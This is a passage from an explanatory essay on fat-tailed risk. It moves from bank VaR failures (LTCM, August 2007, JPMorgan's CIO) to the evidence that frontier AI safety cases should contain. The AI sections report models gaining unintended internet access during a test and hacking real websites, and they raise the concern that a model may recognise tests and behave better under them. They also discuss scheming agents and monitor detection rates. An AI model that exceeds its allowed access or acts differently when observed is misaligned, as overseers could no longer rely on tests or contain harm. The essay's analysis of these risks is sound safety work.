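Under the Gaussian, even a daily loss of 8 standard deviations should not have happened once in the universe's roughly 14 billion years.

Dowd and colleagues agreed that real losses have fat tails but called this irrelevant, because a 25-standard-deviation loss would still be practically impossible even if the decimal point moved by a hundred places. The last column shows that this is wrong for a power law. Under the Student-t, one such loss in a bank's history would be surprising but possible.

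Past records can't rule out a loss of 25 standard deviations. Suppose a fund has 2,500 daily results, and the worst is a loss of four standard deviations. The bound from del Castillo and Puig, which assumes little about the tail, still allows a loss of 25 standard deviations as often as once in about 20 years, at 95% confidence.

Taleb uses a similar claim about LTCM to show how such a loss counts against the model. At least two of the fund's partners described its collapse as a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations, and Taleb asks whether the loss was extraordinary or the Gaussian was wrong. Suppose the only alternative to the Gaussian is a Student-t with two degrees of freedom and the same scale. Bayes' rule gives

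odds on the Gaussian afterwards = odds before × P(loss, if Gaussian) / P(loss, if Student-t)

A loss beyond ten standard deviations has a probability of one in 1.3 × 10²³ under the Gaussian and one in 203 under the Student-t. After seeing such a loss, someone who had thought the two models equally likely should give the Gaussian a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, and someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the Gaussian should give it 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

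The conclusion hardly depends on the choice of alternative. Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability of the loss is about one in 4,800, which is still almost 30 billion billion times the Gaussian figure. The Gaussian model remains implausible even if people discuss only the worst loss among many funds, because under that model the chance of a loss this large among a trillion daily results is about one in 130 billion.

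The calculation is grounds for rejecting a Gaussian with the assumed standard deviation, but it doesn't establish a power law. If the losses were Gaussian and their standard deviation had risen fivefold, ten of the old standard deviations would be two of the new ones. A loss at least that large would have a probability of 2.3%, more than four times its probability under Taleb's Student-t. Taleb accepts that a Gaussian with a changing variance can describe any finite set of heavy-tailed data, but considers such models inadequate because they can always be fitted afterwards.

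Viniar's "several days in a row" is harder to explain with a heavy tail alone. If days were independent, a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom would produce two consecutive days beyond 25 standard deviations about once in 22 million years, so the days must not have been independent.

### Crowded positions

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that the link was other funds' selling. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day it bought the American shares that had done worst the day before and sold short an equal amount of those that had done best. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Rises and falls in the market as a whole should barely affect such a strategy.

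From 7 to 9 August, the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%. The total loss of 6.85% was 7.6 three-day standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily results in 2006. On 10 August it gained 5.92%, or 11.4 daily standard deviations. Over the week it lost only 0.43%. Broad market indexes showed nothing unusual on the first two days.

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its trades pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had sold short. These funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Borrowing made the feedback stronger. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition grew, and Khandani and Lo calculate that by 2006 a fund needed positions of about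 eight times its capital to earn what it had earned in 1998. A fund that keeps this ratio must close $8 of positions for every $1 it loses. At that level of borrowing, the simulated strategy lost just over a quarter of its capital in three days.

The rebound is the best evidence for this explanation. Prices often recover once a forced sale is over, but they probably would not have recovered the next day if bad news had permanently lowered the value of the shares. The simulation showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer funds then held both bonds and shares, so forced sales spread less easily, and that the share-trading funds were smaller and borrowed less.

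In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined individual trades. They found signs that funds had been selling since July, with a short burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others need to sell seem to have withdrawn some of their money, just when the funds most needed buyers. Khandani and Lo still called the account speculative, because all their evidence was indirect. They kept this explanation in the 2011 published version.

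Their figures also show that the size of a loss in standard deviations depends heavily on the years used to estimate the standard deviation. In 2000, a turbulent year for shares, the strategy's daily standard deviation was 1.68%, compared with 0.52% in 2006. Using the 2000 figure, the same three-day loss is 2.4 standard deviations, which a Gaussian exceeds about one time in 107. A cautious choice of years would therefore have removed most of the surprise, even with the Gaussian assumption unchanged.

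Heavy tails in market prices are nonetheless well documented. Taleb took 56 years of changes in the S&P 500 share index, raised each to the fourth power and added them up. The largest single change accounted for 79% of the total, compared with about 0.8% for a Gaussian. The crowding and heavy-tail explanations can both be true, since feedback is one process that produces heavy tails. Khandani and Lo themselves compare August 2007 with the crash of October 1987.

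A risk manager who fitted a better tail to the strategy's returns from 1998 to 2006 would have been describing a market in which fewer funds were making the same trades, with less borrowed money. Data on how much rivals owned and had borrowed would have been more useful, but hedge funds keep such information secret. The warehouse robot doesn't have this problem, because its sensor errors don't depend on how many other robots use the same margin.

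### Models under pressure

When a bank uses a risk measure to set its traders' pay or limits, the traders have a reason to lower the measure without lowering the risk. Till Guldimann, who led the team that developed VaR at JPMorgan, told Nocera that managers who were rewarded for making profits with a low VaR took positions, such as selling insurance against a company's default, that earned small, steady gains but on rare occasions lost huge sums.

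Suppose a trade has a 99.5% chance of earning $1 million and a 0.5% chance of a default that loses $500 million. The chance of a loss is below 1%, so the VaR at a δ of 1% shows no loss, although the trade loses about $1.5 million on average. If three desks each hold one such trade, and the trades are independent, the chance of at least one default is 1.5%. The bank's combined VaR is then $498 million, while each desk reports no loss. The expected shortfall of a single trade is about $250 million, which would reveal the danger, but only if the model includes the 0.5% chance of default. A model fitted to a few years without a default would leave out that chance, and neither measure would then show the risk.

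In January 2012, the VaR of JPMorgan's chief investment office, which held large positions in credit derivatives, rose above its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit instead of reducing the positions enough to comply, and then approved a new model that cut the office's VaR by about half. The positions lost around $6.2 billion that year.

The bank's own inquiry found that staff had run the new model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data by hand, and that the office had pressed the reviewers to approve it quickly. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved every change, making prices look less volatile than they were. If a Gaussian limit for a δ of 1% is half as large as it should be, losses exceed it 12% of the time. At that δ, a spreadsheet mistake like this matters far more than the choice between a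 Gaussian and a Student-t.

### What a few famous failures can prove

People study LTCM and August 2007 because they went badly, and rarely study funds whose limits held. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often VaR models fail or to judge whether firms that used these models did worse than firms that didn't. We also can't separate the effect of the Gaussian assumption from the effects of heavy borrowing, short histories and similar positions, which were present in both cases.

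If a model gives a loss a very small probability, such as one in 10²³, a single occurrence shows that something in the model is wrong, regardless of how we heard about the case. A single failure is only weak evidence against a model with a δ of 1%, because a correct model should fail on two or three trading days a year.

Goldman Sachs provides a counterexample. Nocera describes how its mortgage business lost small amounts on ten days in a row in December 2006. If gains and losses were equally likely, a run that long would occur about once in eight years. The firm compared the losses with its risk models, called a meeting and decided to reduce its exposure, and so avoided the mortgage losses that other banks reported the following summer. Nocera concludes that the models and the judgement of the people who read them both helped. The firm noticed the problem from a series of small losses, without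 needing to estimate a far tail.

### How regulators responded

In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. It required banks to use a δ of 1% over ten days and multiply the result by at least three.

A multiplier of three happens to be about enough for any symmetric distribution with a known variance. For these distributions, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of 7.07 standard deviations at a δ of 1%, which is 3.03 times the Gaussian limit. But the multiplier can't make up for a standard deviation that is estimated far too low. Three times LTCM's monthly limit would have been $1.44 billion, and the fund lost $1.8 billion in August.

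Regulators also required backtesting, in which a bank counts the days on which its losses exceeded its daily VaR. At a δ of 1%, a correct model should average 2.5 such days in 250. The multiplier rises once a bank has five such days, and reaches a value of four at ten days. A correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more, while a model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of four or fewer. One year of results is therefore enough to detect a very bad model, but often not a moderately bad one. At a δ of one in 10,000, a bank would need 120 years without a loss above its VaR to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than δ.

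Nocera blames banks' shortage of capital in 2007 on the decision to accept their own VaR figures. VaR models generally used about two years of data, and 2005 and 2006 were calm. In 2009, the Basel Committee added a second VaR calculated from a period of market stress. The rules it finished in 2019 replace VaR with expected shortfall at a δ of 2.5%, also based on a period of stress. They also assume that some positions take much longer than ten days to sell, which addresses part of what went wrong at LTCM.

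For a Gaussian, expected shortfall at 2.5% is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old VaR at 1%. For the Student-t with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 2.91 standard deviations and the old VaR is 2.62, so the new measure by itself raises the requirement by only 11%. Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest, because a bank must check the size of the worst losses as well as their number. The rules therefore still use VaR for backtesting.

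Canada and Japan had applied these rules by 2024. In 2025, the European Union and Britain postponed their main start dates to 2027. The United States proposed its own version in 2023 but had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

Guidance on model risk covers mistakes that capital formulas cannot account for. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to keep a list of their models, document each model's limits, compare its forecasts with results, and have people independent of its developers challenge it. Nine months later, JPMorgan's reviewers approved the model that halved the investment office's VaR. Britain's bank regulator introduced principles similar to the American ones in 2024.

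## What tail evidence an AI safety case should contain

Bank regulators tell banks which δ to use, which years of data to include and what happens when losses exceed the limit too often. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have no comparable standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that they must decide for themselves how much safety evidence is enough.

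### How developers describe their risks

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the great majority of analyses for frontier AI safety cases are qualitative. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks.

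Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of catastrophic risk and rates the risks in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated the risks of sabotage by Anthropic's models and of help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk for novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary of these findings gives no probabilities and no assumption about tails.

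In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's argument still led to "very low" for the pathways it covers, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

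The August report defines risk as the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm depends heavily on the tail. If the harm from an incident follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, the worst thousandth of incidents contributes 1% of the expected harm. With an index of 1.2, it contributes 32%. A developer who has seen a few hundred minor incidents has probably not seen any from that worst thousandth.

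In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR objects that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour would count against its claim that the model has no dangerous goals. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a small staff survey provided little evidence for the "very low" rating for automated research, but accepted the rating because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

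METR also states its own conclusions in words rather than numbers. It examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents "plausibly" could have started small deployments without human permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

Some published arguments contain numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a safety case for an AI agent that writes code at a company called RobotCorp. It limits the probability of harm without human malice to one in 20,000, divided equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent deliberately works against the company. Confirming either share, one in 40,000, by counting would take about 120,000 independent trials without harm. If the limit applies to a whole deployment,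 each trial would have to be a whole deployment, and nobody can run that many.

Explicit tail assumptions appear mostly in research papers. Touzet and colleagues cite heavy tails as one reason to keep updating risk models. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives a generalized Pareto tail from a simple model in which a system is safe until some parameter, such as its computing power, passes a critical value.

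Suppose the loss just beyond the critical value c is (a−c)^(−r), and so is largest near c. The loss then exceeds y whenever a−c is below y^(−1/r). If a is about equally likely to fall anywhere near c, this happens with probability proportional to y^(−1/r), a power law with tail index 1/r. But in Perrier's worked example, the jump grows with the distance beyond c, and the loss has a power-law tail only if a has one. Perrier has no data to choose between these versions, so a safety case can't yet take its tail from this model.

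### The argument for numbers

If a developer states risks as numerical probabilities, it can add them to bound the total risk, which it can't do with verbal ratings such as "very low". Anthropic divides sabotage into eight pathways. If the probability of a catastrophe were one in 10,000 for each pathway, Boole's inequality would limit the total to one in 1,250, but if it were one in 1,000 for each, the total could be as high as one in 125. Many people would call either per-pathway probability "very low". Numbers also make it easier to say in advance which observations would count against a claim.

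*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) proposes calculating a bound on the probability of harm while the system runs. Before each action, a guard finds the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory of the world that is still plausible given the data. It uses this probability as the bound and blocks the action if the bound is too high. As long as one of these theories is true, the real probability of harm can't exceed the bound.

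Suppose the warehouse robot's guard uses two theories of the sensor's noise, a plain Gaussian and a mixture that includes low sun. With a margin of 47.5 centimetres, the failure probability is one in a million under the Gaussian and 1.7 in a thousand under the mixture. Tests on cloudy days can't rule out low sun, so the guard uses 1.7 in a thousand. But if nobody had thought of low sun, the guard would have only the Gaussian theory and would approve the move.

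*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) limits the increase in risk instead. Its guard withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. An increase of 0.7 about doubles the odds, so a probability of one in a million would rise to about two in a million. The theorems bound the chance that training produces a predictor that breaks the limit despite the guard. The designers still have to specify the harm, and anyone who wants an absolute probability needs to know the starting risk.

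DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a more practical method for robots and drones. Engineers use a statistical model to find conditions in which failures are likely. They run some tests there and the rest under normal conditions, then weight the results to correct for this (importance sampling). If half the tests come from normal conditions, no weight can exceed 2, so the weights can't become heavy-tailed as they can for language models. But if the statistical model misses a kind of failure, that failure will appear only in the normal half of the tests, so the engineers learn no more about it than they would from half as many ordinary tests.

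Doubt about the argument for a very small probability can also outweigh the probability itself. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven independent parts that all had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part.

Suppose the warehouse engineers aim for a failure probability of one in a million and are 95% sure that the sensor's errors are Gaussian. If they are wrong, the errors follow the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the true failure probability is 0.0019. The overall probability is then about 96 in a million, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the errors are not Gaussian. To reduce this to two in a million, the engineers would have to be 99.95% sure that the errors are Gaussian. If that confidence depended on seven independent parts, each would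 need to be about 99.99% certain.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may be able to support a weaker, probabilistic claim with more confidence than an absolute one. The same reasoning favours a moderate δ that the data can support over a tiny one that depends on an untested tail.

### Guarantees that do not depend on a probability

Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. The researchers want AI developers to do the same. The best argument for this is that a hard limit can make the tail irrelevant. If a robot's motor can't drive it faster than 0.3 metres a second, no sensor error, however large, can make it hit someone at 2 metres a second.

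Such a guarantee is much harder to give for a language model's answers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. An algorithm can easily decide whether a requested speed is above 0.3 metres a second, but whether a piece of advice would help someone build a weapon may depend on who reads it and what they already know.

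A guard can avoid this problem by also blocking some permitted outputs, but the paper warns that this can create new risks. For example, a robot that stops at every doubtful reading could block a fire exit. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research into provably safe AI systems.

A proof about a filter also gives no protection while the filter is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. A developer who relies on a hard limit therefore needs evidence that the limit is in force.

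### Harms that nobody has thought of

Some researchers doubt that anyone can give credible probabilities for harms from frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can assign probabilities only to events they can describe, and that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms AI could cause. In older industries, the possible accidents are mostly known. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that data on rare, severe harms are sparse or absent. Developers may have to ask experts instead, but there is little research on how far those judgements can be trusted.

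Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts so that others can reproduce the estimates, although reproducibility does not ensure that they are accurate.

Developers can count harms without listing their causes, as Waymo does with injury crashes, so the objection does not apply to all numbers. But counting works only for harms that are common enough to count or that would have shown up in the tests. With a few thousand tests, the objection is therefore weak against a claimed harm rate of one in a thousand but strong against one in a million.

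An alternative from British safety regulation is to require the developer to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A longer version of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this principle for frontier AI because, if a catastrophe is severe enough, even a negligible probability makes the risk appear infinite. But it's hard to judge whether a measure's cost is out of proportion without at least a rough estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk.

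Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from the whole life of a system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because test planes don't crash. Such evidence can support a tail assumption in a way that more test runs can't, for example by explaining why a sensor never produces certain errors.

### Ten entries for the robot's safety case

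Suppose the warehouse engineers have recorded the sensor's error at 10,000 stops. The errors follow the same Student-t distribution as before, but the engineers don't know this. Their safety case should contain the ten items below, each shown with an invented example. "Published" means the item appears in the literature on safety cases or AI risk, at least in general terms. "Inferred" means it follows from the evidence in earlier sections.

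1. **The event, δ and the number of uses** (published, except for the number of uses). Barrett and colleagues pass on advice to make any probability an explicit part of the argument. The number of uses shows how many failures the claim allows.
   *Robot:* A violation is a stop less than 50 centimetres from a person. δ is one in a thousand per stop, with 95% confidence. At 25,000 stops a year, this allows 25 violations a year.

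2. **The tail assumption and its source** (published for assumptions in general, inferred for tails). DNV wants assumptions stated openly so that others can examine and challenge them. A reviewer should also know whether the assumption comes from physics, from data or from convenience.
   *Robot:* Errors above 26 centimetres follow a power law. This assumption comes from the 100 largest recorded errors, and no theory of the sensor supports it.

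3. **Tail plots and a conservative index** (inferred). Plots let a reviewer see whether the tail bends away from the fitted line. The index should be deliberately low, because overestimating it is the dangerous mistake.
   *Robot:* The Hill estimate is 2.81. The engineers lower it by 30% to 1.97, which gives a margin of 85 centimetres.

4. **Sensitivity to the threshold** (inferred). An engineer who reports only one threshold may have picked the one with the most convenient answer.
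   *Robot:* Without the 30% reduction, the margin is about 60 centimetres using either the 10 or the 100 largest errors, and just over 80 using the 1,000 largest. The chosen margin is larger than all of these.

5. **How far the claim reaches beyond the data** (inferred). A simple measure is n times δ, the number of recorded errors that should lie beyond the level in question. If it is well below one, the claim depends almost entirely on the assumed tail.
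   *Robot:* n times δ is 10. In a second set of 10,000 stops, three errors exceeded the margin. This count alone gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.8 in a thousand.

6. **Kinds of input not tested** (published). No statistic from the tests can reveal a condition that the tests left out. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's eight pathways. Showing that each one is unlikely is weak evidence about other dangers, because Anthropic already had these eight in mind when it built its defences.
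   *Robot:* All tests took place between April and September. From October to March, the robot may not work near the south-facing windows until the engineers have tested it there in low winter sun.

7. **Dependence between failures** (published). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) assigns illustrative reliabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% to a care robot's three layers of protection. If harm requires all three to fail and they fail independently, its probability is one in 2,500. If a single cause can disable all three, it could be as high as 5%.
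   *Robot:* A large error at one stop did not make a large error at the next stop more likely. The bumper, which cuts the motor on contact, has its own power supply and doesn't use the distance sensor.

8. **Severity beyond the limit** (published for severity in general, inferred for the overshoot). Two systems with the same δ can differ greatly in how much harm a violation does.
   *Robot:* An error above 135 centimetres would bring the robot into contact with the person. Under the cautious power law, this could happen at four stops in 10,000, or ten times a year.

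9. **Limits that cut off the tail** (published). Ten collisions a year would be unacceptable at full speed, and a longer margin would reduce them only slowly. A hard limit on speed makes each one less severe.
   *Robot:* A mechanical governor keeps the speed below 0.3 metres a second wherever people work. Engineers check the governor and the bumper every morning.

10. **Monitoring, and an observation that would void the claim** (published). METR's criticism of the sabotage report shows why the developer should choose this observation in advance. The rule should rarely reject a correct claim but quickly reject a badly wrong one, as in the backtesting of banks.
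    *Robot:* An overhead camera measures the distance at every stop. Seven or more violations in 2,000 stops void the claim, and the robot stops work. If the failure probability is exactly δ, this has a 0.5% chance of happening. If it is five times δ, the chance is 87%.

Monitoring is useful only if it detects failures. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during a test, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only in a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

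If a monitor catches each failure with probability d, then n uses without an alarm support a bound of about 3/(nd) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. With d at 10%, the bound is ten times weaker. The engineers can test the overhead camera by staging 50 violations with a dummy. If it catches all 50, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of violations like these.

### When to give no number

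Suppose the warehouse's owner asks for a δ of one in a million. With only 10,000 readings, n times δ is 0.01. The margin is about 28 metres with the cautious index and about 7 metres with the ordinary Hill estimate. Neither is usable in the warehouse, and the engineers can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. They should not claim one in a million for the distance. They can still claim one in a thousand and rely on the speed limit to prevent serious injuries.

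A developer should also decline to give a probability when the tests don't resemble the intended use. METR was concerned that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests. If a model behaves better under test, the 3/n rule doesn't apply to real use, even after a million tests without a failure, and claiming 95% confidence would be misleading. The same applies if nobody can define the harmful event precisely or tell whether it has occurred.

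Declining to give a number shouldn't make a system easier to deploy. The developer should state the strongest bound the evidence supports, and restrict the system to uses for which that bound or a hard limit is enough. If neither is enough for a proposed use, the safety case fails for that use.

Even when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, developers can often give useful estimates of the rates of less severe events. If each of the three hacking incidents came from a single occasion of internet access, the rate was about one incident per 47,000 occasions. If the occasions were also independent and the review found every incident, the true rate was below one in 18,000 with 95% confidence. Anthropic could set a limit on this rate for its next model and check whether the model stays below it.
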